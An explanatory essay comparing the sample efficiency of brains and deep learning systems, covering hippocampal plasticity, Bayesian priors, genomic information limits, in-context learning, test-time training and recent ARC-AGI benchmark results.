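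The neuroscientist Daniel Dombeck told Quanta Magazine that behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) was a powerful mechanism for forming memories, but he has found it in only some hippocampal cells. Most of the evidence for BTSP concerns places, although *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (Dorian, Taxidis and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other kinds of information. One rival mechanism is Hebbian change after a single event. *Remembering the "when"* describes memory models that rely on such changes and cites experimental evidence that they occur.

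The most direct challenge comes from mice born without a hippocampus and with little or no neocortex. *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) tested some of these mice in a maze that took nine turns to solve. Ordinary mice learned it in about ten round trips. The mutant mice took two to three times longer, but they found good routes and learned later mazes faster, and one still knew a maze after a 34-day break. *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such mice were slow to discover the reward but then learned a short route to it in one shot, much as normal mice did.

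These animals developed without the missing parts, so other regions may have taken over some of those parts' functions before or soon after birth. A mouse that lost its hippocampus as an adult might do worse. Still, the results show that a brain can learn a route quickly without hippocampal place cells. *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* points to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in habits and movement, where a few electrical pulses can strengthen a synapse. But those synapses carry signals from the cortex, and the mutant mice lack most of their cortex, so their fast learning probably needs another explanation.

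## How much fast learning depends on prior knowledge

Tse's rats may have learned their later pairs in one trial because they knew more by then, without any change in how they learned. Prior knowledge could also explain a lot of other fast learning.

### One marble from a bag

Suppose two people each take one marble from a bag of ten, and both marbles are red. They want to know whether the other nine are red too, and both use Bayes' rule:

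P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the bag and *d* is the draw. P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the draw, and P(*d* | *h*) is the probability of that draw if the hypothesis is true. The sum covers all the hypotheses.

The first person knows nothing about such bags and gives every number of red marbles, from zero to ten, the same prior of 1/11. After they draw one red marble, the probability that all ten are red is 1/(0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1), or 0.18. Even drawing nine red marbles in a row would raise it only to 0.91.

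The second person has opened many bags from the same factory, and 98 per cent of them held a single colour. This person's prior is 0.49 for all red, 0.49 for no red, and 0.02 spread evenly over the mixtures. After this person draws one red marble, the probability that all ten are red is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.01), or 0.98.

The second person learned more from the same marble because of what they had learned from the earlier bags, and a count of marbles from the new bag leaves out that prior knowledge. But if the new bag is one of the rare mixed ones, the same knowledge will make them confident and wrong until they see another colour.

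### Taking prior knowledge away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues but left the layout and solution unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

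| What the version hid or changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| What each object was, by drawing it as a plain block | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces would hold or lift the player | 4.7 |
| The meaning of objects, with coins for monsters and fire for ladders | 6.1 |
| Surfaces again, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| Which blocks were objects at all | 7.7 |
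| All the visual cues about objects together | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, died 40 times on average, and often said they could finish only by memorising the route. Many gave up, so 20 minutes is probably an underestimate of the time needed to finish.

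To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, with an added reward for curiosity, on smaller versions of them. Hiding the meaning of objects, their usable surfaces or their locations made no significant difference to the agent. When similar things no longer looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many actions. The agent's image network applies the same filters across the whole screen and so treats similar patterns alike, which is a prior its designers built in. Dubey and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this.

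Object cues don't account for the whole difference between people and the agent in this experiment. On a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the object cues in the other game slowed people down about elevenfold. If the two games are comparable, the agent would still need more than 100 times as many actions as people without those cues. Those people still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. The rest of the gap could come from that knowledge or equally from a better way of learning, and the experiment can't separate the two.

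Dubey and colleagues also built a game in which prior knowledge hurt players' performance. A robot and a princess stood in an open space with rewards hidden around it. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building prior knowledge into programs

The opposite test is to give a machine some of what people know. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that some objects move by themselves or chase others, and that things happen when objects touch. It then works in a cycle:

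1. It uses Bayes' rule to find the description of the game that best explains what it has seen, including how each type moves, what each kind of collision does, and how to win or lose.
2. It picks out pairs of object types that it has never seen touch, and makes finding out what happens a goal.
3. It simulates possible moves with its current description and chooses a plan that leads towards winning or towards one of these tests.

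With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, but 125 yes-or-no observations could single out one of them if each ruled out half of those remaining. EMPA starts by treating all the descriptions as equally likely. Its prior knowledge consists of what the descriptions can express and the assumption that the same collision always has the same effect. It therefore avoids a type of object after one fatal collision with it, whereas an improved version of DeepMind's DQN typically made the same mistake hundreds or thousands of times.

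Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn as plain coloured blocks. They scored learning efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. People were more than 100 times as efficient as the improved DQN on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22.

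EMPA had two advantages that people lacked. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to make sense of an image, and the games were written in the same language it used to describe them. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might work less well where the world doesn't fit the program's hypotheses as closely. Knowledge of objects wasn't enough by itself. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random exploration, it failed on many of the games.

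Commenters on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagreed about what this implies. One thought it irrelevant to deep learning because EMPA isn't a neural network. Another replied that if known algorithms with informative priors match people, much of people's efficiency must come from priors. I think the second commenter slightly overstates this. EMPA shows that priors can produce human learning speed on such games without a special learning rule, but people might still have one.

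Handwriting is a similar case with real images. In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum review progress on a test they introduced in 2015, which uses characters from 50 alphabets. The learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. Their own program treats a character as a set of instructions for a pen. As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, it searches for instructions that could have produced the image, and can then run them with small variations to draw new examples. The program's prior favours strokes and joins that people commonly use.

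This program made errors on 3.3 per cent of trials, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for people and 13.5 per cent for a simple image network. Before the test, it had already learned from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of how people drew them. When it learned from only five alphabets beforehand, its error rate rose slightly, to 4.0 or 4.3 per cent depending on which five were used. With the same reduction, the error rate of a network designed to learn from one example rose from 13.7 per cent to about 30 per cent.

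Networks can learn a suitable prior themselves if they have enough background data. By 2019, a network trained on rotated and distorted copies of the 30 alphabets had reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent, and *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as close to optimal on this part of the test. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* reports that a network could learn a new category of photographs from as few as two positive examples if it described pictures by their resemblance to categories it already knew, as a person might describe a platypus as a bit like a duck and a beaver. The network needed many more examples when it used simpler visual features from earlier layers.

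### A good starting point can wear off

A network could also learn a prior that someone has chosen. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. They drew 25,000 languages from a distribution that favours simple rules. For each language, they trained a copy of a network on some strings, tested it on others, and adjusted the original network's parameters so that the next copy would learn better. The resulting network learned new patterns from a few examples and learned some aspects of English grammar better than an ordinary network did.

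In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors…"*, Well and colleagues (2026) object that a good starting point isn't a prior in the strict sense. In Bayes' rule the prior affects every conclusion, but starting parameters only determine where gradient descent begins, and training can move away from them. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes over the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, its predictions for new strings got worse.

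They also tested a language in which each string has some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After 1,000 examples, the network had a perfect score on the 25 most common strings. It predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 *a*'s, but the longest training string had 16, so it had generalised to some extent. A Bayesian program that had learned the rule would be right at any length. The network's starting point gave it useful knowledge, though this was less durable than a true Bayesian prior.

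### What evolution could have supplied

People acquire much of their prior knowledge in childhood. But a common reply to the comparison of word counts is that evolution pretrained the brain. On this view, a newborn is like a trained network that needs only some further training.

The genome is too small for that to be literally true. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits:

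3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes each, about 13,000 times the capacity of the human genome. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates how much information a full list of the brain's connections would take. Picking out one nerve cell among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, even without their strengths. That is about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The tiny worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and its genome could hold a complete table of their connections 2,000 times over.

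By this calculation, the genome can't hold a list of the brain's connections, but it may still supply a lot of useful information. At 4 bits a token, the 280 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood come to 140 megabytes, less than a fifth of the genome's capacity. It is unclear how much of the genome is available for such knowledge, since only 1 to 2 per cent of it codes for proteins and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

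Zador argues that the genome encodes **wiring rules**. A single rule, such as "connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours", can wire a network of any size. Such rules can produce elaborate innate behaviours. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. Zador describes evolution and learning as two loops, in which evolution slowly adjusts the rules and each animal learns using the brain they produce. The genome can pass on only a limited amount of information, a constraint Zador calls the **genomic bottleneck**, and this may favour general rules that work for many tasks.

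In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with two networks. They gave every unit in a large network a label, a short string of zeros and ones. A much smaller network, the "genome", took the labels of two units and produced the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the large network's weights.

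A genome with 322 times fewer parameters than the large network produced a version of it that classified handwritten digits with 94 per cent accuracy before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained one. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was still 79 per cent. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks.

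These results help explain inborn abilities, but they are weaker evidence for fast learning. On colour photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher score but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. In a harder test, however, passing on compressed first layers from a photograph network helped with learning house numbers, more than copying the layers directly did. The compression was also far milder than the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's calculation.

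The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposes that much of the knowledge evolution built into the brain is in reward functions and other training signals. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he contrasts the simple losses of machine learning, such as next-word prediction, with many specific signals that might switch on at different stages of a child's development. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that a reward function can be one line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space.

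Marblestone draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly inborn part that steers the learning. For example, an inborn circuit might make a baby flinch at something small and dark that moves quickly towards it. Another circuit learns to predict the flinch from whatever the baby perceives and thinks just before. Years later, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch, although evolution could not have encoded them.

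Marblestone's essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant learns without labeled pictures. The infant has an inborn tendency to notice when one thing sets another in motion, and can use these events to learn what hands look like. Since people usually look at what their hands are doing, the infant can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

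The evidence for the theory is suggestive. A 2023 atlas of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of distinct cell types in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, as one would expect if those regions have specific, inborn wiring. But this finding doesn't show how much an animal's rewards speed up its learning, and Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes attributes the efficiency gap mainly to the brain's learning algorithm.

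The genome could supply a third thing, the learning algorithm itself. Gradient descent can be written in one line, and a rule like BTSP would not need many more. Patel thinks evolution found good training settings and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the parameters happens during life. If so, evolution did something closer to the work of AI researchers than to pretraining. The appeal to evolution then does little to support the view that the brain learns in the same way as a network, because people may inherit a better learning procedure.

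### The next skill

Patel's point about marginal efficiency is a stronger reply to the argument from priors. Even if pretraining on trillions of tokens only made up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should then learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs, and companies wouldn't need to buy so much expert data.

Driving is Patel's best example because his comparison includes the learner's earlier life. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Adding 16 years of waking experience brings the total to roughly 93,000 hours, and Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times that much data. The order of magnitude is plausible, since Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's total, though Tesla may not have trained on all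 of it.

Byrnes makes the same point. He argues that if existing methods were as good as the brain's, someone could let a general learning program explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. This would be so much easier than the car companies' approach that somebody would already have done it. The LessWrong post replies that the network also has to fit in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and small models need more data. The post gives a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried it, and two years is still much longer than 20 hours.

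Patel's other example, learning a new programming language, has been tested more directly. Models can adapt to new material in a prompt without changing their parameters, and if they do this well enough, they don't need expert data for every skill. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave leading models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model scored above 11.2 per cent in any of the deliberately strange languages that programmers rarely use, even with examples or several attempts in the prompt.

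In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) then let models run their programs, see the errors and keep files from one problem to the next. The agents received no solved examples and could submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4, also used in the earlier test, now solved 99.7 per cent of the problems across four of the languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent, and the weakest of the six agents solved 11.3 per cent.

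The two best agents relied heavily on what they already knew. In Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, they wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. A human programmer might well do the same. When Sharma and colleagues banned this technique, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Claude's from 64 to 27. The weaker agents were much worse at learning the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems unaided, 12 after reading an explanation of the strategy, and 64 when given working helper code.

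This is good evidence against Patel's claim as it applies to programming languages, at least for the strongest models. These models needed a way to test their work, but they didn't need professors. They had probably read about the languages in pretraining, but the earlier test shows that this wasn't enough to use them. The claim holds up better for driving and robotics, where each attempt takes time and a mistake can break something. The agents' learning was also temporary, since their parameters didn't change during a session. An agent that started again without its files would have to work out Brainfuck again.

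## Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-5.4 got better at Brainfuck by using the results of earlier attempts, which were in its prompt and files. Researchers call this **in-context learning**, which means adapting to material in the prompt while the parameters stay fixed.

It also works on a much smaller scale. Suppose a prompt contains two lines in an invented notation:

7 @ 2 = 77

4 @ 3 = 444

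A current language model asked to complete "5 @ 4 =" will normally write 5555. The first line alone leaves the meaning of @ unclear, since 77 is also 7 times 11, but the second line rules out multiplying by 11.

### How attention uses an example

Attention makes this possible by letting each token draw on earlier ones. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each earlier token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and the output is a mixture of the earlier tokens' values *v* in those shares:

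output = Σ softmax(*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Given the prompt "wug red, dax blue, wug", a transformer's first attention layer can add to each word a record of the word before it, so that "red" carries the information "comes after wug". In a second layer, the last "wug" produces a query that matches this information. If "red" scores 4 and "blue" scores 0, they get 98 and 2 per cent of the attention, and the model predicts "red". Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found such pairs of layers in real transformers in 2022. The pairs formed at about the point in training when the models suddenly got better at using earlier text.

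The parameters determine only how the layer computes queries, keys and values. With the same parameters, the model will therefore complete "wug" with "red" after one prompt and "green" after another. The keys and values contain what the model has picked up from the prompt, and the chip holds them in the key-value cache. Handling the @ notation takes more layers, because the model has to work out what the second number does as well as look something up.

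### A slow process that builds a fast learner

Nobody programmed this ability into language models. Documents often introduce new things, such as a character's name or an abbreviation, and a model has a lower loss if it uses the start of a document to predict the rest. Gradient descent therefore favours parameters that do so. On this account, pretraining is a slow learning process that produces a faster one, which works within a single prompt.

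The inner learner may use a form of gradient descent, as von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022). Suppose a prompt gives the answer 2 for the input (1, 0) and the answer 3 for the input (0, 1), and the task is to predict the answer for (1, 1) with a weighted sum. If the weights start at zero and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η = 1 multiplies each input by its answer and adds the results. The weights become (2, 3), so the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5.

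Attention can reach 5 without ever computing the weights. It compares the new input with each example's input, which gives 1 both times, and uses the results to add up the answers: 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. The two calculations always agree, because

(Σ *y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ) · **x** = Σ *y*ᵢ(**x**ᵢ · **x**)

where **x**ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the examples' inputs and answers and **x** is the new input. The left side is a step of gradient descent followed by a prediction. The right side is attention without the softmax, with the examples' inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new input as the query. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small attention-only transformers trained on simple regression tasks ended up with this solution, and that deeper ones used an accelerated version of it.

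*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes this even for such tasks, arguing that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Near the solution, such a method roughly squares the remaining error at each step, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Gradient descent that halved the error each time would need ten steps for the same improvement. If this is right, gradient descent can train a model that then learns from its prompt in fewer steps than gradient descent would need.

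Most of the evidence on both sides comes from fitting straight-line relationships. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard even to define what learning gradient descent would mean for functions in general. Nobody has shown that a large language model follows a procedure this simple when it reads prose.

### Whether to call it learning

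Some researchers reserve "learning" for changes to the parameters. They think examples in a prompt mainly point the model to a task it already learned in training. Others use the word for any adaptation that improves performance, as OpenAI did in the title of its 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

The first description fits a prompt with three English words and their French translations, since the model could already translate. It fits less well when the prompt contains newly invented facts. Even then, the model has usually learned in pretraining how to reason about such facts, but people also rely on earlier learning, just as the children who worked out that "chromium" was a colour already knew what colours were.

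The practical differences between in-context learning and training matter more than whether both are called learning. In-context learning is temporary, as it was for the Brainfuck agents, whereas changes to parameters last. It is also limited by how much fits in the prompt. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or 23 days of language at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour. In Li's 7-billion-parameter example, the key-value cache for such a prompt would take up about 500 gigabytes.

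Patel's greatest concern is that skills don't accumulate. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his account of writing an essay with a language model. The model's suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then became good as it picked up his style from the corrections, but it had lost this understanding by the next session. Patel compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written notes to the next, so no child learns to play.

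Thezvi replies that a model can take in far more notes than a child can, write its own tools, and restart from the same state as often as the teacher likes. Thezvi suggests that putting a collection of past corrections at the start of each prompt might be enough. This is a good answer for preferences and facts that someone can write down, but it is less convincing for skills like playing the saxophone. Thezvi's solution there is to write a program that controls a robot, which avoids the question of how the model would learn.

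### The same facts in the prompt and in the parameters

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model often uses facts better when they are in its prompt than after training on them. This suggests that learning from a prompt is not only a weaker, temporary form of training. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through **fine-tuning** (further training of a pretrained model).

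One set of facts described fictional celebrities, with sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". For some of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. In the test, the model had to choose which of four names matched a description. With all the facts in its prompt, it got nearly every answer right. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, much worse than guessing, because it consistently favored names that had come after a description in training.

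Another set replaced the words in a real body of knowledge about animals and objects with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". The prompt again worked better overall, both for reversing facts and for combining them, but its advantage was smaller and nearly disappeared for categories about which the model was given only one fact. The results were similar for an invented procedure that resembled taking derivatives.

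Prompting was at a disadvantage on the largest datasets because Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents, as the model handled longer prompts poorly. They also tested only one model, which is now old. Still, the study shows that part of deep learning's poor efficiency comes from how fine-tuning stores facts. The same network can draw conclusions from facts in a prompt that it can't draw after gradient descent has put those facts into its parameters.

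This also counts against the simplest version of von Oswald's account. If reading a prompt had the same effect as a few steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the two should generalise alike. The inner learner could still be using gradient descent on its internal descriptions of the text, which the experiment didn't examine.

### Reinforcement learning from one problem

Gradient descent sometimes produces a large improvement from a single example. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on one problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

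The word "one" refers only to the number of different problems. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem at each step and could train for about 1,400 steps, or about 1.4 million attempts, before its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish. Even then, its answers to other problems remained readable and accurate.

The training seems to have mostly brought out abilities the model already had. In one of the problems that worked well, the model has to find the speed of the wind on a sail, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048. The untrained model usually got everything right up to that step, and 58 per cent of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key gives 12.8. Training on a slightly wrong answer to a problem the model could nearly solve can't have taught it much mathematics.

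Wang and colleagues also tried training with no reward for correct answers, only an incentive to produce more varied text. This raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. With some problems, much of the gain may have come from teaching the model to format its answers as required, although the sail problem gave a further improvement. They found that formatting also accounted for a large part of the gain from the full set of problems.

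A later study, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that one specially designed problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did. It also describes the example as one that "elicits" the improvement. In both studies, the models acquired most of the skill during pretraining. A person who suddenly does better after one hint from a coach may also have learned most of the skill earlier, so improvement after one example is weak evidence about how either learner acquired it.

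### ARC-AGI and its interactive version

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new from very little. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations.

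Models can now solve over 90 per cent of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the 2026 contest, where programs had to run offline, was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games and counts the player's actions. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. To set a standard, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Leaving out the people who didn't finish probably makes this standard harder to beat. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than the human standard (Zeng,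 Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

Scores rose very quickly. The table gives results on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the software shortens when it gets too long.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up (%) | With reasoning kept (%) |
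|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept and its effort setting at maximum, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. This is the clearest case so far of a model with better marginal sample efficiency than people on new tasks. The agent that Dubey and colleagues tested in 2018 needed far more actions than people.

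The model used computation in place of experience, writing down each game's rules in a shorthand it had invented and working out its moves before making them. A full set of runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. The games are predictable and have fixed goals, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

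Much of the improvement came from better use of memory. At a low effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent in the standard set-up and 98.0 per cent when it kept its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. Some of that gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher setting and keeping the better result, but the model's parameters stayed the same throughout.

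The contest entry that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* also relied on the prompt and on files of confirmed and rejected rules. It used one GPU for nine hours and scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard without training on any of the test games.

### Does ARC reward human vision?

In the LessWrong discussion in which Byrnes took part, one commenter cited a paper called *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* and objected that ARC favours people because they already have human priors. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the puzzles rely on "core knowledge", which children typically acquire before the age of four, but explains that the public puzzles are meant to teach all of it to any system that lacks it.

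But examples in the prompt may not give a model the fluency that people gain from years of seeing. A person looking at an ARC-AGI-3 game sees shapes, gaps and what look like walls, whereas the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, each representing one of 16 colours. It has to infer that neighbouring cells of the same colour might form an object.

The objection therefore weakens the older argument that people's lead on ARC showed they had a better way of learning, but not the recent results, since the models overtook people despite this disadvantage. The models had enormous amounts of pretraining to make up for it, so ARC measures how well a learner uses what it knows and gives little evidence of how efficiently it acquired that knowledge.

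Small models without that pretraining give some idea of the difference it makes. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random parameters on about a thousand puzzles, including the solved examples from the test puzzles but not their hidden answers. The run took an hour and a half on one gaming GPU, and the model solved 44 per cent of the public test puzzles. Vakde did build in some spatial knowledge by giving the network each cell's position in the grid. The same approach solved only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, though Faisal reports that another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, has since reached 35.69 per cent.

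### Writing the prompt into the parameters

Vakde's method is an example of **test-time training**, in which a model changes its parameters after it sees the task. A typical version for ARC puzzles that starts from a pretrained model works as follows:

1. The program hides the answer to one of the puzzle's solved examples.
2. It makes many variants of the puzzle by rotating the grids and swapping colours.
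3. It trains a copy of the model for a short time to fill in the hidden answers.
4. The copy solves the real test grid, and the program then throws the copy away.

Test-time training was the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, when the best score on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles reached 53.5 per cent. It helps a model learn more from a few examples, but each puzzle needs its own training run, and what the model learns from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

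Tandon and colleagues applied a similar idea to long texts in 2025. Their 3-billion-parameter model kept training on the text as it read, storing the content in its parameters instead of in a growing cache. On 128,000 tokens of text, it ran 2.7 times faster than a model with full attention and predicted the next token about as well. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail from earlier in the text, which full attention does easily.

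**Continual learning** is more ambitious, because the changes have to last and later learning must not destroy them. Lampinen and colleagues tested one way to make facts more useful once they are in the parameters. They put the facts in a prompt, had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning text. The fine-tuned model then did nearly as well on the celebrity test as a model with the facts in its prompt, and it did better on several other tests. One of the researchers was McClelland, whose 1995 theory proposed that the hippocampus similarly prepares new experiences for a slower learner. The method requires more computation before training, because the model has to reread the facts and write about each of them.

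In 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write better study notes for itself. The model read a passage, wrote notes, fine-tuned on them and answered questions without the passage. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to better answers. Accuracy was 33.5 per cent after fine-tuning on the passage alone and 47.0 per cent with the improved notes. Testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because it required a separate round of fine-tuning. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied more.

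Lasting changes also make a model less efficient to serve, because requests that use different parameters can't share a single read from memory. A separately trained 7-billion-parameter model for each user would add another 14 gigabytes to store, and to read each time the model is used. Engineers reduce this storage and reading by training a small add-on and leaving the main parameters unchanged. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of add-on multiplies two narrow tables, each with 4,096 by 8 numbers, and adds the product to the original. Together, the narrow tables contain 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the original. Their small size limits what the add-on can change, so it suits a writer's preferences better than a large body of new knowledge.

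Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks the remaining problem is one of degree. He thinks people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment, in his view, but they are improving at both. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for learning within a session, but they don't show that a model can keep what it learned, since it starts the next game with the same parameters.

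## Whether the gap shows that the brain is a different kind of learner

People learn from little data and retain what they learn from one day to the next, so critics of deep learning often conclude that the brain is a different kind of learner. This claim could mean four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| What might differ | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The rule for changing connections | A network learns from far fewer examples when only its rule changes, and recordings show that synapses follow that rule |
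| The arrangement of memories | A network becomes nearly as quick as people when it gains a fast, lasting memory |
| Built-in goals and priors | People lose most of their speed when these don't fit the task, and networks speed up when they receive them |
| The number of connections | An ordinary network as large as the brain learns from as much data as a child gets |

More than one of these four could be true. Counting examples can't show which, because any of them could reduce the data a brain needs.

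### Another rule for changing connections

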